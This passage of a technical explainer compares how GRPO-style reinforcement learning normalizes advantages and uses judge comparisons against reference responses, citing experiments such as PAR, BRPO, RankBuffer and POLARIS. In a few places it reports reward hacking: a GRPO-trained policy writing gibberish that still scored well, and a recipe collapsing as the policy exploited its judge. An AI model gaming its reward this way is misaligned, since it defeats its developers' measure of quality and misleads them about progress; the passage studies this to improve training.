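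The ratio v/σ² never exceeds 1, because the reward variance σ² includes the variance v of the random error. The ratio can be read as the share of the reward variance that is noise. In the running example, an error with variance 0.01 would make up half of the variance on prompt A and 0.5% on prompt B. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the total variance equal on both prompts, which gives A's noise more weight in the batch, but it leaves A's own signal-to-noise ratio unchanged because it scales signal and noise together.

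In Sokoban, one of the tasks in RAGEN-2, the model pushes boxes to target positions on a grid. It receives a reward of 10 for finishing and a penalty of 0.1 per action, so failed attempts of different lengths can have slightly different rewards. Suppose eight attempts all fail without moving a box onto a target, seven of them after ten actions and one after nine. The shorter failure gets a GRPO advantage of 2.65, the same as the only correct answer among eight to a mathematics problem. Without dividing by the standard deviation, its advantage would be 0.09.

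However, RAGEN-2's main argument also gives a reason to keep the division. Wang and colleagues find that when rewards vary little, the reward's gradient weakens while the gradients of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus (a term that encourages randomness) stay about the same. Those two terms then dominate, and the model drifts towards reasoning that barely depends on the input. Dividing by a small σ̂ strengthens the reward's gradient relative to theirs.

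Their own comparison favours GRPO over Dr. GRPO. Across four tasks, Qwen2.5-3B reached an average peak success rate of 67.5% when trained with GRPO and 55.8% with Dr. GRPO. Nearly all of this gap comes from FrozenLake, where the rates were 70.9% and 23.2%. FrozenLake is a navigation task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. On the other three tasks, the two methods differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. Dr. GRPO's undivided rewards may have been too small relative to the other loss terms on FrozenLake, but a single failed run could also explain the gap.

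RAGEN-2 drops prompts with low reward variance from each update, which removes trivial reward differences before the division can inflate them. The filtering raised GRPO's average by 3.7 points and Dr. GRPO's by 0.8.

Hou argues, conversely, that the division protects training from a faulty checker. If the checker reverses its verdict with probability ε, the expected reward for a response becomes (1 − 2ε) · r + ε. Hou reasons that GRPO cancels this change exactly, because its advantages stay the same when rewards are rescaled and shifted.

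That invariance applies to the actual rewards in a group, which are still 0 or 1 after the reversals. The checker's reported pass rate becomes p̃ = (1 − 2ε)p + ε, and the expected update becomes (1 − 2ε) · w(p̃) · ∇p. With ε = 0.1 and groups of eight, the update keeps 80% of its size at p = 0.5 but only 72% at p = 0.05, where false positives raise σ̂. The division thus makes the reduction slightly larger on hard prompts. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs still achieved 91% and 106% of the accuracy gain from an exact checker. The division's invariance cannot fully explain why training tolerated the errors so well.

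### Experiments on the division

Ge and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. All versions subtracted the group mean and used the same optimizer. They differed only in whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by one standard deviation for the whole batch, or by nothing. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained for 500 steps with groups of eight on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. These are the final accuracies over three runs:

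| Divisor | GSM8K, easier problems | GSM8K, harder problems | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gave the highest score in every column, 2.1 to 4.2 points above no division. With three runs per version, these differences are about 2.6 to 5 standard errors. All versions used the learning rate that worked best without division, so that choice is unlikely to have favoured GRPO.

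Dividing by the batch's standard deviation achieved 38% to 48% of the gain without changing the prompts' relative weights in a batch, so reweighting prompts cannot explain the whole gain. A plausible reason is that this divisor shrinks as accuracy rises, which acts like a rising learning rate. Dividing by it doubles advantages when half of all responses are correct and multiplies them by 4.6 when 95% are. The optimizer, AdamW, would only partly cancel this gradual increase. It adjusts its steps to the usual size of past gradients, but with the settings used here it averages them over roughly 1,000 steps, which is longer than the whole run.

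The advantage was less clear on a 7-billion-parameter model. In a single run on harder MATH problems, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave a score about 6 points higher than not dividing on AMC, a small set of competition problems. In three runs on a mixture of easy and hard problems, accuracy on the training problems was 85.9% when dividing by the group's standard deviation, 85.4% when dividing by the batch's, 86.1% with no division and 87.1% with IS-GRPO. The spread between runs was 0.6 points for each method.

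Ge and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference to the model's accuracy before training. It already solved 68% of these problems, so few prompts still produced mixed groups, and those groups had similar pass rates. They also calculate that with groups of eight, the division can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of 1.5.

Hou found no clear effect either. He trained OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K for 80 steps, also with groups of eight. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% in one run of standard GRPO. The standard error from the 1,024 test problems alone is about 1.6 points, and Dr. GRPO also changed the length normalization. A version that divided by the group mean scored within the same narrow range as the other variants.

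At a larger scale, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared the same three divisors on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 responses each, and they ran their initial comparisons for about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. To compare methods, they fitted a curve to the pass rate R on held-out problems as a function of computation C:

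R − R₀ = (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max is the level where performance would eventually flatten out, and B and C_mid describe how quickly it gets there. All three divisors performed similarly. Khatri and colleagues conclude that normalization mainly affects the speed of training and hardly changes the final level. Other choices mattered far more, such as computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, which raised the estimated final level from 0.52 to 0.61.

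*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, also found no significant difference between the three options in test performance or in how response length grew.

We'd expect the small effect seen in these comparisons, because with groups of 8 to 16 and rewards of 0 or 1, the division changes the relative weight of prompts with 5% and 50% success rates by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7. None of the comparisons included groups of 64, where the reweighting is stronger. They also didn't cover reward models whose scores vary much more on some prompts than on others, as with prompts A and B, where the division can change relative weights tenfold.

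### Which training recipes keep the division?

Open recipes from 2025 made different choices:

| Recipe | Divisor |
|---|---|
| DAPO | Group's standard deviation |
| *Reasoning Curriculum* | Group's standard deviation |
| *Magistral* | Minibatch's standard deviation |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch's standard deviation |
| ScaleRL, by Khatri and colleagues | Batch's standard deviation |
| Dr. GRPO | None |
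| PVPO | None |

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains a model first on mathematics and then on other kinds of reasoning, uses DAPO's version of the algorithm. Both *Reasoning Curriculum* and DAPO keep only mixed groups, so σ̂ is never zero. With 0/1 rewards, σ̂ also can't be very small, and is at least 0.33 in a mixed group of eight.

Magistral and ScaleRL use a divisor shared across the batch, although their experiments showed little difference from dividing by each group's standard deviation. The Magistral team wanted to avoid giving extra weight to easy and hard questions. In ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues considered the batch divisor theoretically sound and found it marginally better.

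The term "batch normalization" can refer to two different changes. ScaleRL subtracts each group's own mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. *Part I* (2025), a study of common training tricks, uses the same definition as REINFORCE++, which takes both the mean and the standard deviation from the batch. Every sample on an easy prompt can then get a positive advantage.

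## What if a judge compares each response with a reference inside GRPO?

Subtracting a reference response's reward has no effect in GRPO. If c is the reference's reward and the algorithm subtracts it from all k rewards before computing the group mean, the result for response i is

(r_i − c) − (1/k) · Σ (r_j − c) = r_i − r̄.

The reference term c cancels in every group, not just on average, and doesn't change the group's standard deviation. It also cancels in RLOO, because c appears in both the response's reward and its leave-one-out baseline. PVPO avoids this cancellation only because it replaces the group mean with a stored average.

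The reference doesn't cancel when a judge, usually another language model, compares each response with it and returns a verdict or a probability. The reference becomes part of the reward because the judge's output is not a difference between two separate scores. Developers often prefer such comparisons for essays, advice and other open-ended tasks, where separate scores are hard to calibrate.

### The probability of beating a reference

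Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with reward r beats the reference with probability

u = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)).

Training with u as the reward raises the policy's win rate against the reference. The per-prompt offset cancels in r − r_ref, but the reference's quality still affects how much u rises when a response improves. If a response starts level with the reference, raising its score by 1 raises u from 0.5 to 0.731. If it already leads by 4, the same improvement raises u only from 0.982 to 0.993, about a twentieth as much.

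On prompt B of the running example, the four samples score −3, −1, 1 and −1. Their advantages depend on the reference as follows:

| Reward | Values for the four samples | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, with or without subtracting a reference | −3, −1, 1, −1 | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 |
| Probability of beating a reference that scores 0 | 0.05, 0.27, 0.73, 0.27 | −1.13, −0.24, 1.61, −0.24 |
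| Probability of beating a reference that scores −5 | 0.88, 0.98, 1.00, 0.98 | −1.72, 0.46, 0.79, 0.46 |

With the stronger reference, the update mainly makes the best sample more likely and the two middle ones less likely. With the weaker reference, it mainly makes the worst sample less likely and the middle ones more likely.

The reference also changes the objective. Suppose one style of answer always scores 2, while another scores 0 or 5 with equal probability and so averages 2.5. Against a reference that scores 0, the steady style wins 88% of the time and the variable one 75%. Against a reference that scores 5, the steady style wins 5% of the time and the variable one 25%. So comparison with an easy reference rewards consistent answers more, while comparison with a hard one rewards risky answers more. But the best single response is the same for every reference, because u always rises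 with r.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which stretches the flattened differences again. In a group of two, win probabilities of 0.982 and 0.993 give advantages of −1 and 1, the same as probabilities of 0.5 and 0.731. The two pairs count equally even if the judge's probabilities contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, which would put the first pair in the wrong order about 21% of the time and the second almost never.

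### Does flattening high rewards help?

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses u as the reward and calls the method Preference As Reward (PAR). The starting model generates the reference responses, and a new response's reward is its average win probability against them. The flattening is deliberate, because a reward model's high scores are its least trustworthy. In the paper's tests, the reward model's predicted win rates tracked those of an outside judge up to about 0.8 but were unreliable above that.

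The first test of PAR used PPO on Gemma2-2B. After one pass through about 33,000 training examples, the policy trained on raw rewards won 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general user requests. The policy trained with PAR won 70.8%. But rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, reached 67.0% without a reference response.

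Both methods shrink the reward while the KL coefficient stays at 0.005, so the KL penalty becomes relatively stronger. This may explain part of the gain, since a larger KL coefficient also improved the win rate with raw rewards. The sigmoid worked much worse when applied to raw scores without a reference, but one reference response worked about as well as ten.

Fu and colleagues argue that bounded rewards make the value network's task easier. Their theorem limits the variance of the return to 1/(1 − γ)², which is one million at their discount factor of γ = 0.999, so the bound is too loose to show much about actual training. The value network's loss was steadier with PAR than with raw rewards, which is better evidence for their claim.

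PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no value network. In dialogue training with Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with raw rewards fell from about 68% to 52%, while PAR finished near 62%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, raw rewards finished slightly higher, at 84% versus 81% for PAR, and the two Gemma models showed no large difference. Each win rate comes from 256 test prompts, so its standard error is about 2 to 3 points.

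Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the missing value network. Another likely reason is that their GRPO version divides the win probabilities by their standard deviation within each group. When all responses score far above the reference, this division restores the differences that the sigmoid was meant to suppress.

### Keeping a fixed reference hard to beat

A policy eventually becomes better than a fixed reference. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company dealt with this when training Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. For each open-ended prompt, the team stored one response from another model as the "anchor". They checked candidate anchors for factual errors and outdated information, and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed.

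A judge model compared each of the policy's answers with the anchor on nine criteria, such as correctness, focus and tone. It returned one of five levels, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored, which the team converted to rewards between 0 and 1 for GRPO. Rewards were saturated at the start of training when the anchors were too easy, and by the end when the anchors came from mid-sized models. When every answer in a group receives the top level, all advantages are zero.

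The team also modelled how quickly rewards rise. With standardized advantages, the expected reward grows at a rate proportional to

Cov(r, (r − r̄)/σ) = σ,

so progress slows as the rewards on a prompt become more alike. After the team fitted one learning constant on a single run, this equation predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

Five levels worked better than the alternatives the team tried. When the judge scored answers separately, the scores in each group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. Rewards computed from the judge's preference logits were close to the maximum even for tiny or nonexistent improvements.

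Judges also tend to favour the response in a particular position. The Beam team fixed the order for each prompt so that the bias would help or hurt every answer in a group equally and cancel. The bias cancels exactly only if it adds the same amount to every reward. If the scale has a top level, an answer already there can't gain anything, so the bias acts partly like a weaker or stronger anchor.

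The first version of the recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge, and the second plateaued. The final version kept improving, and human raters preferred Beam to GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, in 56.3% of comparisons. The team changed judges, anchors and penalties between versions, so these results don't show how much the choice of anchor contributed.

### Using a random group member as the reference

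*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which picks one of the k sampled responses at random as the reference. A judge model scores each response side by side with this reference, and the advantage is 1 if the response scores higher and −1 otherwise. BRPO doesn't subtract the group mean or divide by the standard deviation, on the grounds that these advantages already average zero. Jia, Yang and colleagues considered using a good response from an earlier training step as the reference, but rejected the idea because the policy would soon surpass it.

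The reference is one of the trained samples, so it isn't obvious that the gradient estimate is unbiased. For any other response i, let h(y_i, y_ref) be the judge's verdict. Since y_i and y_ref are drawn independently, the average of h(y_i, y_ref) · s_i with the reference held fixed is the gradient of the policy's expected verdict against that reference. Averaging over references then gives g_W, the gradient of the policy's expected verdict against a frozen copy of itself.

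The reference ties with itself, so it gets an advantage of −1 whatever its quality. A constant times the score function averages to zero. The expected gradient per response is therefore

((k−1)/k) · g_W.

This is the same shrinkage factor that the group-mean baseline causes, so BRPO has no bias in direction, at least before it filters prompts. However, its objective changes at every step because the opponent is always the current policy.

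Advantages that average zero over many draws can still all push in the same direction within one group. If the reference is the best response, every advantage is −1 and the update pushes down all k responses. Suppose the judge is consistent and never finds a tie between different responses, score size is independent of quality, and the true gradient is small. BRPO then has about three times as much noise as comparing every pair and averaging the verdicts. For a group of 16, comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, while BRPO takes 15. Subtracting the average verdict of the other non-reference responses would remove about a third of BRPO's noise without extra comparisons.

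BRPO limits the problem by dropping prompts with lopsided verdicts, which in a group of 16 means that fewer than 4 or more than 12 responses beat the reference. With a perfectly consistent judge, it would drop 7 out of 16 prompts on average. For any given reference, this filter doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient, for the same reason that keeping only mixed groups doesn't change it when rewards are 0 or 1. But it makes the policy learn mostly from comparisons with its own middling responses.

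Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base mainly on Chinese writing tasks. On their own test set, the policy trained with BRPO scored 3.84, and the one trained with GRPO and a conventional reward model scored 2.83. The GRPO policy had learned to write gibberish that still scored well on a public benchmark. When training started from a fine-tuned model instead, BRPO scored 3.93 and GRPO scored 3.69. Human evaluators preferred BRPO in 28 of those comparisons and GRPO in 18, with 120 ties. Their preference for BRPO could be chance, and the two methods also used different reward models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the random reference.

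### Stored references or comparisons within the group?

*RankBuffer* (2026) contains a closer comparison. All its methods trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 1,000 open-ended prompts, with eight responses per prompt and the same judge model. One method rewarded each response for its wins against seven stored responses from a public dataset. Another rewarded it for wins against the other seven samples in its group, so both gave every response seven opponents. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of chat and writing:

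| Source of the reward | Average score | Judge calls during training |
|---|---|---|
| A separate score for each response | 53.1 | 31,000 |
| Wins against seven stored responses | 51.6 | 219,000 |
| Wins against the other seven samples | 57.7 | 104,000 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 37,000 |

Comparisons within the group beat stored references by 6.1 points. They also needed about half as many judge calls, because each comparison gives a verdict on two trained responses. Stored references did slightly worse than separate scores. A plausible reason is that two responses that both beat all seven stored references receive the same reward, however much they differ. The result may not hold for better references. The original stored-reference method samples them from a reference policy, whereas this version took them from the dataset. The same judge model also scored the benchmarks.

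The RankBuffer method combines both approaches. It initially stores four responses per prompt, ordered by quality. The judge places each new response in this order, then directly ranks any that landed in the same interval. The k samples receive evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1 according to their final rank. A perfectly consistent judge would therefore give the same rewards whichever responses were stored. The stored responses reduce the number of comparisons without changing the objective.

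Stored responses can be useful even when the policy has surpassed them. If all eight samples beat the best stored response, the judge still ranks the samples against one another. Without this ranking, the average score fell from 57.3 to 54.3.

RankBuffer also adds some of the policy's responses to its stored list during training. Freezing the list after the first pass through the data lowered the score to 55.0. But in a variant whose list began with the policy's own responses, freezing the list raised the score from 55.3 to 56.5, so it remains unclear whether updating the list helps.

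Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent benefit from comparisons within the group in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports. After one pass through the data, rewarding each response's win rate against its group gave a benchmark score of 46.3, compared with 42.8 for the best method that scored responses separately. After two passes, the scores were 50.6 and 50.7. Their own method, which runs repeated knockout tournaments among the samples, averaged 47.1 after one pass and 51.8 after two across ten settings, but scores differed by up to 11 points between settings.

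Rewards based only on rank or within-group win rates discard the size of an improvement, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. They also have the same average in every group, so developers can't use even the raw training reward to measure progress.

### When rewards depend on the other samples

The proof that the leave-one-out baseline is unbiased assumes that each reward depends only on its own response. If a response affects the rewards of the others, it also affects its own baseline. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

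Let own(y) be the average reward that response y receives, and ext(y) the average total reward of the other k − 1 responses when y is in their group. To raise the group's average reward, training should reinforce responses according to

own(y) + ext(y).

RLOO instead reinforces them according to

own(y) − ext(y)/(k − 1),

because it subtracts the other responses' rewards. GRPO without division by the standard deviation follows the same direction. With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is a constant and drops out. Otherwise, training penalizes responses that help the rest of the group.

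Rewards for diversity show the problem most clearly. Suppose two responses have qualities q₁ and q₂, and both receive a bonus d for being different from each other. Their difference in reward is

(q₁ + d) − (q₂ + d) = q₁ − q₂.

In groups of two, a symmetric pairwise bonus cancels just as a shared reference reward does, so the policy learns nothing from it and no multiplier helps. The bonus keeps a third of its proper weight in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight, and the share never reaches one half. Developers can compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight.

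A reward that multiplies quality by diversity causes a similar problem, which no multiplier can fully correct. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with such a reward on open-ended prompts. With groups of two, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers among ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the policy answered 23 in seven of ten samples.

Team-GRPO, a proposed alternative to GRPO, gives each response an advantage equal to k times the change it makes to the group's average reward. Policies trained this way gave 4.56 distinct answers. Larger groups helped GRPO, but with groups of eight its policies still gave 3.51 distinct answers, compared with 4.55 for Team-GRPO.

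Within-group win rates also depend on the other samples, but this is harmless here. They always average ½ within a group, so GRPO's baseline is constant. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's gradient is unbiased for the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, with no factor of (k−1)/k. RLOO makes this gradient too large by a factor of k/(k−1) because it leaves each response's own reward out of the baseline. This reverses the usual case, where including that reward causes the scaling error.

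When a judge compares each response with a fixed reference, its verdict depends only on that response and the reference, so the RLOO and GRPO baselines work as they do with ordinary rewards.

### Training on the reference itself

A reference can also enter the update as a response to imitate. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to write stories, using 1,388 pairs of prompts and human-written stories. For each prompt, the policy generated five stories, and the human story joined them as a sixth member of the group. A language model scored all six separately. The human story's advantage was

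A* = α · (r* − r̄) / σ̂,

where r* is its reward, and r̄ and σ̂ come only from the five sampled stories. The weight α rose from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps.

The human story doesn't change the advantages of the sampled stories because r̄ and σ̂ exclude it. But the update also includes A* times the human story's score function. Like GrammarRL's beam-search output, this story was not sampled from the policy, so Rajendhran and colleagues call the method biased. The added term acts like supervised training on the human story, with a strength that depends on how far r* exceeds the policy's average reward. If the average exceeds r*, the term pushes the story's probability down instead.

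A* can also be large. The advantage of a sampled story can't exceed 2 in a group of five, but A* has no such limit. If the human story is 0.3 above the average and σ̂ is 0.05, A* is 2.4 even with α at 0.4.

On 180 test prompts, the untrained model scored 18.5 for story quality, plain GRPO with six sampled stories per prompt scored 49.7, and POLARIS scored 52.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from plain GRPO. Supervised training alone on the same stories lowered the score to −60.6.

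On the 30 prompts that asked for the longest stories (8,000 to 12,000 words), POLARIS led GRPO by 44.1 to 37.7. No training story was longer than 4,000 words, so the human references may have helped the policy sustain quality beyond the lengths it was trained on. With only one training run per method, chance could also explain the difference.
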